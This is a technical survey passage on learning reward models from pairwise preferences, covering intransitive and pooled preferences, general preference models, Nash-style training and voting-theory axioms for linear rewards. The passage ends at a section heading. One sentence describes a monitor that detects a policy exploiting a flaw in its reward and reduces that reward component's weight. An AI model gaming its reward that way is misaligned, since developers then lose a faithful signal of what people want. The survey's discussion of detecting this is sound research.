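$$\text{weak:}\quad P(A \succ C) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{strong:}\quad P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$$

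The cycle violates both weak and strong stochastic transitivity, and the 90% example satisfies both. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. These preferences satisfy the weak version because people still prefer A to C more than half the time, but they violate the strong version because 60% is less than 73%.

No model that passes score differences through one increasing link function, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model, can represent preferences that violate strong stochastic transitivity. If A outscores B and B outscores C, A's lead over C is at least as large as either of the other leads. The model must then predict that people prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C.

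A single score can fit the 90% example if the link function levels off, but no link function lets it fit the cycle. Christiano and colleagues used a function that levels off when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If people answered at random 20% of the time and otherwise agreed on the order A, B, C, the higher-ranked answer would win every comparison 90% of the time.

### Pooling people who disagree

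Neither example requires anyone to be inconsistent. Divide people into three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The pooled preferences form the two-thirds cycle, a voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. One person can produce the same cycle. If the three rankings are by accuracy, clarity and tone, someone who picks whichever answer wins on two of the three qualities will always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

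Pooling can also produce the 90% example if 90 people rank the answers A, B, C and 10 rank them C, B, A. The vote shares are the same as when 20% of labels are coin tosses.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, which can include an annotator's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes that an answer wins against the others. The theorem assumes that the model can give each answer any score, that annotators see all pairs equally often, and that data are unlimited.

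If we ignore the small penalty that keeps the scores finite, the model's best fit predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score.

The majority's favourite can lose under this rule. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
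|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A is the first choice of 60% of people, so it beats both B and C, yet the model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B. Choosing B is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. C's influence is harder to defend, because A would have scored higher than B if C had not been in the data.

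The 60% can also make A come first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's Borda count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Pooled comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers a response's usefulness by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour the response without the information. The labels would be the same if the 20 points were 2 or 200. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average usefulness from such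 comparisons, even with unlimited data.

One remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and a wide range is a sign of hidden context. It was tested on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. A distributional model did so on 32% with its average score, and on 13% with the first percentile of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The safety gain came from scoring answers by the low end of the range, since the average score did worse than the ordinary model.

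### Annotators who notice only part of an answer

People who agree completely can also give votes that no scores fit, if some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing models the log-odds for a pair as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that the annotator would find after full consideration, $\beta$ is the attention that the pair receives, and $\eta$ is a pull unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. The form is inspired by rational inattention, an economic theory of how people spend limited effort on information, but Xing adopts it as an assumption.

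If attention is the same for every pair and nothing else influences the votes, the scores are only stretched or shrunk. Problems arise when attention varies between pairs. Let the true qualities of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps C breaks off mid-sentence, which makes it easy to see that B is better, while A's advantage is a correction that takes several minutes to check. In Xing's example, the log-odds can be 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, which correspond to votes of 60%, 60% and 88%.

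The majority picks the better response in every pair, but the loop sum is 2.0, and the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write B. The votes closely resemble those of the divided population in the previous example, where B was a reasonable compromise. Here B is worse, but the labels alone do not distinguish the two situations.

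More labels don't help, because they determine only the product $\beta\Delta$, not $\beta$ or $\Delta$ separately. A 50–50 vote can mean that two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. Xing suggests recording how long annotators take to choose. In data on 25 people choosing between tilted bars, a choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but average response times fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. This was a visual task, so it is weak evidence about how people read chatbot answers.

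### How common are cycles?

Most preference datasets can't be used to identify preferences that no single score can express. If each answer appears in only one comparison, the comparisons form no loops, so some set of scores will order every pair correctly.

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. After filtering, the data contained 15,001 votes on 32 models. Fitting one best-fitting score per model left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, while sampling noise alone would leave about 2.5%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The excess was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and no single cycle stood out.

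In practice, the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, compared with 0.08 for the two-thirds cycle. But these votes are pooled over many prompts and voters, and pooling could create cycles or hide ones that exist on single prompts. In competitive games, intransitivity can be much more common. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) fitted a flexible model to matches in the video game *StarCraft II*. For over 70% of player triples, the model estimated that one player does at least as well against the winner of a match between the other two as against the loser.

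Cycles in a model judge's preferences are easier to count, because a developer can ask the judge about every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the answers of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both GPT judges are old models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, no cycles between models remained.

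*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B on two preference datasets. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges that reasoned in writing before comparing two answers were more accurate but also more intransitive.

Researchers disagree about what to do with these cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as a fault and removes them from the data used to train judges. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the cycles often come from several consistent rankings inside one model. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large to be noise around one ranking, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed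 fixed.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores. On human answers about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, one set of scores favored saving children and pregnant women and accounted for 59% of choices. A second favored saving doctors and executives and accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%. Across the seven models, the mixture usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single set of scores. However, correlated errors could produce similar results, and Chawla and colleagues have no independent check that the separate rankings are real.

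Some of the rankings were wrong. When comparing the populations of American cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is actually 19th. A reward model that reproduced every cycle in a judge's labels would reproduce errors like this along with real differences in values.

### A model that can represent cycles

A network that takes both answers as input and is trained to predict the winner can represent cycles, but comparing 100 answers with each other then takes 4,950 runs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general preference model that needs only 100 runs, because it processes each answer separately and represents it with a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score.

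In the simplest version, answer $i$ has an embedding $(a_i, b_i)$, and the log-odds of $i$ over $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = \lambda\,(a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive weight that depends on the prompt. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, a property called skew symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and embeddings of the form $(r_i, 1)$, the formula becomes $r_i - r_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

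To represent a cycle, place the answers at equal distances around a circle:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

Leaving out the weight, the three comparisons are:

- A over B: $1 \times 0.866 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.866$
- B over C: $(-0.5)(-0.866) - 0.866 \times (-0.5) = 0.866$
- C over A: $(-0.5) \times 0 - (-0.866) \times 1 = 0.866$

With $\lambda = 0.80$, each of the log-odds is 0.69, or $\ln 2$, and the model reproduces the two-thirds cycle exactly.

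Two dimensions cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats A, B and C. On the circle, an answer beats those that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so A, B and C would all have to lie in the half-circle anticlockwise from D, but three answers that form a cycle cannot fit in one half. The full model therefore sums several two-dimensional blocks, each with its own weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough blocks it can represent any set of log-odds.

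*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this pattern of one dominant answer and a three-way cycle. The two-dimensional general preference model failed on it. A successor that uses separate dimensions for the ranking (one) and the cycle (two) learned faster than a four-dimensional general preference model and ended up more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their model on cycles, where it reached 100% accuracy and Bradley-Terry models reached 50% to 63%. A single score can get at most 67% of the comparisons in a three-way cycle right. But they built these cycles by switching criteria, for example by choosing A over B for honesty and B over C for helpfulness. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's overall preferences contain them.

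On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general preference model scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry scored 74.9% when both used a 2-billion-parameter encoder. With an 8-billion-parameter encoder, they scored 91.9% and 90.6%. The general preference model's ability to represent cycles is unlikely to explain the gain, because RewardBench tests separate pairs of answers, and a single score could in principle get every pair right. The extra dimensions may instead make the model easier to train.

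### Training a policy on comparisons

A general preference model can predict how A fares against B, but it has no number for how good A is. In a cycle there is no best answer for the policy to learn. Training needs a different target, and the usual one comes from game theory:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that an answer from policy $\pi$ beats one from a rival policy $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if it can choose its answers at random. Zhang and colleagues cite several methods with this target, including Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

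In the two-thirds cycle, the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that always produced A would lose to C two thirds of the time. If 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the equilibrium policy always produces A, because A beats both B and C, but B gets the highest Bradley-Terry score.

This target is harder to train for. Against a fixed rival, the win rate is a linear objective, an average over the policy's answers. But the rival has to improve too, and when preferences form a cycle, training can move a policy that mostly writes A towards C, then B, then A again. Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for their training method, general preference optimisation (GPO), which uses log-odds in place of win rates. The theorem covers the average of the policies from all rounds, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after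 $T$ rounds. Their experiments ran for three rounds and tested each round's policy separately.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of reward model in a method based on GRPO. For each block, the method averages an answer's results against the policy's other answers to the prompt. It rescales these averages so that no block dominates, then adds them up across blocks. A monitor checks whether the differences between answers are becoming concentrated in one block, which may mean that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward. When they are, the monitor reduces that block's weight and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

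Both teams trained Llama 3 8B policies and measured their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These are the results after the third round or epoch with 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Training method | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Bradley-Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| GPO | General preference | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |
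| GRPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.5% | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | General preference | 48.3% | 56.5% | 1,600 |

With GPO, the general preference model raised the raw win rate but made answers much longer, and its advantage disappeared in the length-adjusted win rate. The newer method improved both win rates and produced shorter answers.

We can learn little about cycles from the improvement. If a group contains answers A, B and C from a balanced cycle, each beats one and loses to another, so its average score is zero and the cycle has no effect on the policy. One block can represent such a cycle, but the length-controlled win rate was 44.2% with one block and 56.5% with three. Most of the gain seems to come from keeping several dimensions of quality separate during training.

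## Which rankings can a linear reward produce?

A reward model may be unable to reproduce people's preferences even when they contain no cycles. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, so if the features are fixed, the developer can adjust only the weights, and there are rankings that no choice of weights will produce. A different link function doesn't help, because it changes the probabilities the model derives from the scores but not the order of the scores.

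### Length as the only feature

Suppose the only feature is length, and three answers have lengths 1, 2 and 3. The score is $r = w\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length and $w$ is the weight. The ranking from best to worst is 3, 2, 1 if $w$ is positive and 1, 2, 3 if $w$ is negative. No weight produces the other four of the six possible rankings, so the answer of medium length can never be best or worst.

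With a single weight $w$, each extra unit of length adds $w$ to the score, so the score gap between lengths 1 and 2 always equals the gap between lengths 2 and 3. If the model predicts that 73% of people prefer length 2 to length 1, it must also predict that 73% prefer length 3 to length 2.

Suppose that 80% of readers prefer the medium answer to the short one, 80% prefer it to the long one, and readers split evenly between short and long. A model that can give each answer any score fits these votes exactly, with 1.39 for the medium answer and 0 for the other two. If length is the only feature, the best weight is zero, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

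Adding squared length as a second feature solves the problem:

$$r = w_1 \ell + w_2 \ell^2, \qquad r_2 - r_1 = w_1 + 3w_2, \qquad r_3 - r_2 = w_1 + 5w_2$$

$r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the scores of the three answers. The two weights can set the two gaps to any values, so all six rankings become possible. The weights $4\ln 4$ and $-\ln 4$ produce scores of 4.16, 5.55 and 4.16, which match the readers' votes. This is still a linear reward, though no longer linear in length.

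With a fourth answer, of length 4, some rankings are impossible again. The score is now a parabola in length, with one peak or one dip, so no weights can rank lengths 1 and 3 above both 2 and 4.

A preference for whichever answer is closer to some ideal length $u$ is a special case of the two-feature reward. The score is the negative squared distance from the ideal, $-\ell^2 + 2u\ell - u^2$, which has a weight of −1 on squared length and $2u$ on length. Varying $u$ produces four of the six rankings of lengths 1, 2 and 3, all except the two that put the medium answer last. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) counts the rankings that distance from an ideal point can produce for $n$ items with $d$ features. The number grows roughly as $n^{2d}/(2^d d!)$, far more slowly than $n!$, the number of conceivable rankings.

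### Counting the reachable rankings

With more features, the same limit has a geometric form. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the feature lists of two answers. Answer A scores higher than B when

$$w^\top (x_A - x_B) > 0$$

The weight vectors that satisfy this condition fill half of the space of possible weights, and those that favour B fill the other half. A flat boundary through the origin separates the two halves. With $m$ answers there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and their boundaries cut the space into regions. All the weight vectors in a region produce the same ranking, so a linear reward can produce only the rankings that have a region.

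If there are two features, the boundaries are lines through the origin. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and 45 different lines cut the plane into 90 wedges, so at most 90 rankings are reachable out of $10!$, or about 3.6 million. These are the counts for ten answers in general position, meaning that their features have no special alignment:

| Features | Reachable rankings of ten answers | Share of all rankings |
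|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 9 or more | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward with $d$ features can produce at most $m^{O(d)}$ rankings of $m$ items, where the exponent grows at most in proportion to $d$. For a fixed number of features, the total number of possible rankings, $m!$, eventually grows much faster.

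The last row of the table follows from a result in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, where Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) prove that a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to $d+1$ answers in general position. The encoder in a reward model built on Llama 3 8B produces 4,096 features, so a linear reward could put a few dozen answers to one prompt in any order and with any gaps, provided the features distinguish them.

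But the same weights have to work for every prompt. A dataset of 40,000 pairs, each with its own prompt, has 40,000 reward gaps, and the model has only 4,096 weights to set them. For most ways of labelling those pairs, no choice of weights will produce the labels, although one may exist if the labels follow a regular pattern.

Even with many features, an answer may be unable to come first. If an answer's features are an average of other answers' features, its score is the same average of their scores, so it can never beat all of them. The medium answer in the length example has this problem.

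Ge and colleagues give a case in which no linear reward can rank the most popular answer first. Six answers each have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1, with one answer of each sign for each of three features. A seventh has features (¼, ¼, ¼). Three people, each with their own linear reward over these features, put three different answers first and all put the seventh second, so a majority prefers it to each of the others. Under any single linear reward, the seventh answer scores a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is less than the largest absolute weight. One of the other six always scores exactly that absolute weight and so ranks above the seventh. A model with a free score for each answer would rank the seventh first.

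### Two requirements from voting theory

When people disagree, a developer who fits one reward model to their comparisons is combining their preferences, much as an election combines votes. Ge and colleagues therefore test linear rewards against requirements from voting theory. They assume that each voter ranks the answers by a personal linear reward, so a linear reward can produce any single voter's ranking. They also assume that the developer sees every voter's complete ranking.

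Pareto optimality requires the model to give answer A a higher score than answer B if every voter prefers A to B. All the standard voting methods meet this requirement when they can output any ranking.

Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the majority ranking if some choice of weights can produce it. The majority ranking is the one that orders every pair of answers as a majority of voters does. The requirement does not apply if the majorities form a cycle, so no such ranking exists, or if no weights produce the majority ranking, as with the seven answers above.

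### How the fit can reverse a unanimous preference

A linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can fail both requirements. Ge and colleagues start their proof with three answers:

$$a = (2, 1), \qquad b = (1, 1), \qquad c = (0, 0)$$

A share $p > 1/2$ of the voters ranks three answers in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, and the rest rank them in reverse. With weights $(w_1, w_2)$, the reward gap between $a$ and $b$ is $w_1$, and the gap between $b$ and $c$ is $w_1 + w_2$. These two gaps can take any values, so with these features a linear reward can rank the three answers in any order.

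The voters split $p$ to $1-p$ on each of the three pairs. The Bradley-Terry model can't match all three splits, because its odds multiply. Since the loss is convex and treats the two smaller gaps alike, the best compromise makes them equal. Call this common gap $t$. The gap between $a$ and $c$ is then $2t$, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = 2p$$

For $p = \tfrac{3}{4}$, the solution is $t \approx 0.76$. The model predicts splits of 68%, 68% and 82% instead of 75% for each pair.

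Equal gaps require $w_1 = t$ and $w_1 + w_2 = t$, so the best weights are $(t, 0)$. The second feature gets no weight, even though it separates $c$ from the other two answers and may matter a great deal to the majority. The first feature already spaces the three answers equally, which is all the best fit to these comparisons requires.

This does no harm until a comparison depends on the second feature. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each answer:

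$$a' = (2 - \varepsilon,\ 1), \qquad b' = (1 - \varepsilon,\ 1), \qquad c' = (-\varepsilon,\ \delta\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulates the case with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 2$, where the majority has weights (1, 1) and the minority has weights (−1, 0). The scores are then as follows, with the last column showing the weights fitted to the three original answers at $p = \tfrac{3}{4}$:

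| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3.00 | −2.00 | 1.520 |
| $a'$ | 2.99 | −1.99 | 1.512 |
| $b$ | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.760 |
| $b'$ | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.752 |
| $c'$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.008 |
| $c$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Every voter prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the model gives $c$ the higher score, which violates Pareto optimality. Refitting the weights to all six answers changes them only slightly, to about (0.74, 0.02), and the order stays the same. The model also violates pairwise majority consistency, because weights (1, 1) would produce the majority's ranking but the fitted weights don't.

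The mistake remains after fitting because it adds little to the loss. The features of $c$ and $c'$ are so similar that their scores stay close under any moderate weights. Bringing $c'$ level with $c$ would reduce the loss on that pair by less than 0.004 per voter. Doing so would require a much larger second weight, which would disturb the equal gaps and raise the loss on the other pairs by about 0.02.

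(The original proof has a slip. It makes $\delta$ less than 1 but gives the majority weights (1, 1), and such voters would prefer $c$ to $c'$. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains a wrong weight vector and that a correct one establishes the result. A larger second weight for the majority is enough.)

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure in terms of a budget. Disagreement between voters keeps the reward gaps finite, which limits the size of the weights. Fitting the model uses this budget on the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are the ones that occur often or involve large feature differences.

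A limit on the weights can do the same even with only one annotator. Suppose three answers have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the annotator's weights are (0.1, 1), so the annotator ranks the first answer highest, the third next and the second last. If the developer requires the weight vector to have length 1, the best fit is close to (1, 0), because that makes the first answer's lead as large as possible. The third answer then scores below the second, although the annotator prefers the third. Without the limit, larger weights could fit the annotator's ranking more and more closely. The penalties that developers use to keep gaps finite can therefore also change the order of close answers.

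### Other losses do not help

Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with another common one leaves the problem in place. Write the loss on a comparison as $\ell(z)$, where $z$ is the rejected answer's score minus the chosen answer's. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward can fail both requirements if

$$\inf_z \ell(z) < \ell(0)$$

and the loss is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The first condition says only that some gap must give a lower loss than a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss and the exponential loss all qualify, and so does the loss for Thurstone's model. The theorem shows that bad cases exist for each of these losses, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur.

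Another option is to replace the individual votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. With almost any nondecreasing loss, this guarantees pairwise majority consistency, but it can still violate unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that the same is true of every method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair and must output a linear reward.

The proof uses nine answers. One of them beats each of the others by a majority, but no linear reward can rank it first, for the same reason as the seventh answer in the earlier example. Whichever answer is ranked above it, there is a group of voters with the same majority choices who all prefer the majority winner to that answer. Majority labels are the same for a 51% majority as for a unanimous vote, so they provide no way to determine which answers must not be ranked above the winner.

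Ge and colleagues propose a remedy, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that uses both kinds of information. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats by a majority. For first place, the method chooses the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some weights can rank first without violating any unanimous preference. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping the first choice fixed, and continues down the list. Each step uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether suitable weights exist.

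The method satisfies both requirements. It also guarantees that an answer most voters rank first comes first, and that the method's top answer stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking. But it requires a single set of weights that agrees with every unanimous preference. If voters' rankings are not linear in the features, such weights may not exist, and the method then returns no ranking.

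The Copeland method also determines only the order of the scores. Many weight vectors produce the same ranking, and the method doesn't guarantee one whose score gaps match the votes.

Rawat compared the two approaches on the six answers, with 60% of voters in the majority and noisy labels. At 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley-Terry fit violated both requirements in all 30 runs, and the Copeland method never violated either. The Bradley-Terry violations became more frequent as the number of comparisons grew, so too little data did not cause them. However, both methods usually put $a$ first, and their top answers gave the minority the same low score, so a developer who kept only the highest-scoring answer would have seen no difference.

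### Free scores and learned features

Pareto optimality fails because the features are fixed. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) studied models that give each answer its own free score. When fitted by maximum likelihood, these models, including Bradley-Terry, always respect unanimous preferences. If all pairs are compared equally often, this is because free scores rank answers by their Borda count. When everyone prefers A to B, A has the higher count, since it does at least as well as B against every other answer and also wins their direct comparison.

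Even when scores don't have to be linear in the features, the ranking they produce can still go against the majority, as Noothigattu and colleagues also show. In the earlier example, the first choice of 60% of people came second, and better features would not change that.

Most reward models lie between these two cases. They can't set each answer's score independently of the others, but their features aren't fixed either, because developers usually train the encoder together with the last layer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the 2024 proof, describes the linear model with fixed features as a convenient special case.

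Training the encoder can change the features. In the length example, an encoder whose only feature is length could learn to output closeness to medium length instead, and a single positive weight would then rank the medium answer first. In the six-answer example, the encoder could move $c'$ away from $c$ in a direction that raises the last layer's output. The limit therefore matters mainly when the developer freezes the encoder, or when its features lack the distinction that people care about and training fails to add it.

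Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitting a more flexible model on top of frozen features can still reverse a unanimous preference. This holds when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Two features and three voters are enough in both cases. But a more flexible model needs a larger counterexample, with eight answers for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. For the neural network, their construction uses 27 answers with two hidden units and 1,683 with ten.

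They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks on frozen features and to complete language models of a fixed size. If so, violations would remain possible even when the encoder is trained. But a large encoder can adjust many more features than these small networks, and nobody has shown that such violations are common in reward models trained end to end.

Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that Pareto optimality matters more when the voters are a few written principles. Some developers have a language model compare answers on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then train one reward model on all the comparisons. One answer may often be better on all three, in which case a reward model that scores it lower is hard to defend.

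### Changing the data or the weight of each comparison

In the six-answer example, the unanimous preference has little influence because the two answers' features are so close. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear reward always satisfies Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the feature differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. The proof covers the usual convex losses and requires at least two voters with different preferences. The guarantee extends to pairs that are missing from the data, but majority consistency can still fail.

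A developer can equalise the differences by rescaling each one to length 1 before computing the loss:

$$x_A - x_B \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x_A - x_B}{\lVert x_A - x_B \rVert}$$

In the six-answer example with $p = \tfrac{3}{4}$, this changes the fitted weights to about (0.74, 1.40), which produce the majority's ranking and put $c'$ above $c$. Rescaling isn't always enough, because some directions may still be much more common than others. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest correcting this by giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons, but they don't test either method. Covering every direction evenly would be difficult with thousands of features.

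Rescaling also changes the meaning of the gaps. If A and B are nearly identical and C is very different from both, rescaling gives the choice between A and B as much influence as the choice between A and C. This helps get the order right, but it makes the fitted weights less accurate for predicting how often people would choose one answer over another from the original features.

A different reweighting addresses the number of near-copies rather than the order within each pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 70% prefer B to C. With free scores and equally frequent comparisons, A comes first, with an average vote share of 57.5% against 55% for B. If the developer adds a paraphrase of C that people like exactly as much, B's average rises to 60% and A's falls to 56.7%, so B comes first although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

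Halpern and colleagues describe a loss, proposed by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, that corrects for this. It weights each answer by the share of the feature space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, and multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. If C and its paraphrase split C's original weight between them, A comes first again. If the loss includes a small penalty on large scores and votes change smoothly with the features, adding a near-copy changes the other scores very little.

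This guarantee applies to free scores and depends on a good measure of similarity between answers. It also requires near-copies to receive nearly equal scores, which is undesirable when two answers differ by a single word that makes one of them wrong.

### Searching for weights with fewer violations

Instead of adjusting the loss, Nasipuri and colleagues search directly for weights that agree with unanimous and majority preferences. Their method gives each training answer a correction on top of its linear score:

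$$r(c) = w^\top x_c + s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the correction for answer $c$. The method first removes enough majority preferences to break any cycles. With corrections, the scores can always match the remaining majority preferences and every unanimous preference. A linear program finds weights that keep the total size of the corrections small, and adds an extra penalty for each pair that the weights alone rank incorrectly. New answers have no corrections, so the developer keeps only the weights.

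The method was tested on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. A frozen text encoder supplied 768 features for each statement. The test fitted one set of weights to 2,000 statements from 500 questions and counted how many preferences those weights reversed. It was repeated with the features compressed to fewer than 768.

| Features | Bradley-Terry, all preferences | Linear program, all preferences | Bradley-Terry, unanimous only | Linear program, unanimous only |
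|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |

With all 768 features from the frozen encoder, there was a linear reward that agreed with nearly all the preferences, so the encoder was not the main obstacle. The Bradley-Terry fit didn't find that reward, perhaps partly because Nasipuri and colleagues kept every Bradley-Terry weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps.

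The two methods also handle narrow majorities differently. A 3 to 2 vote, the narrowest majority in a group of five, is weak evidence about what other people would prefer. The Bradley-Terry loss treats such a pair as close to a tie and will reverse it to fit a 5 to 0 vote better, while the linear program uses the same margin for both. This may explain why, with 500 or 150 features, the Bradley-Terry fit reversed more preferences overall but fewer unanimous ones.

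Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same rankings they used to fit the weights. Weights that reproduce every 3 to 2 vote among five people may be fitting chance differences between the groups, so the test doesn't show which method would better predict new people's preferences or rank new statements.

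## Why do distinguishable answers get nearly equal scores?

Training may give two answers nearly equal scores even when some choice of weights would separate them. RewardBench includes a pair of short programs that differ by a single letter. Both are meant to return the largest prime factor of a number $n$ by trying every candidate $j$ from 2 up to $n$. The correct program checks whether $j$ is prime, but the other checks whether $n$ is prime, and it always returns 1 because the task rules out prime values of $n$. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model ranked the faulty program above the correct one.

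Whether two scores count as nearly equal depends on the model that produced them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines 27 reward models and warns against comparing raw score gaps between them. One measure of occupational bias averaged 27 points for one model and 0.002 points for another. A gap of half a point would be small in the first model and very large in the second, so a gap is better judged against the same model's gaps on other pairs of answers.

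With a linear last layer, the distance between two answers' features also limits the gap between their scores:

$$|r_A - r_B| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h_A - h_B \rVert$$

If the weight vector has length 1 and the features of A and B are 0.1 apart, the scores of A and B differ by at most 0.1. The model then can't predict that more than 52.5% of people prefer A. To predict 90%, it would need a weight vector at least 22 times as long, which would usually widen the score gaps between other answers too.

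### When the encoder merges two answers

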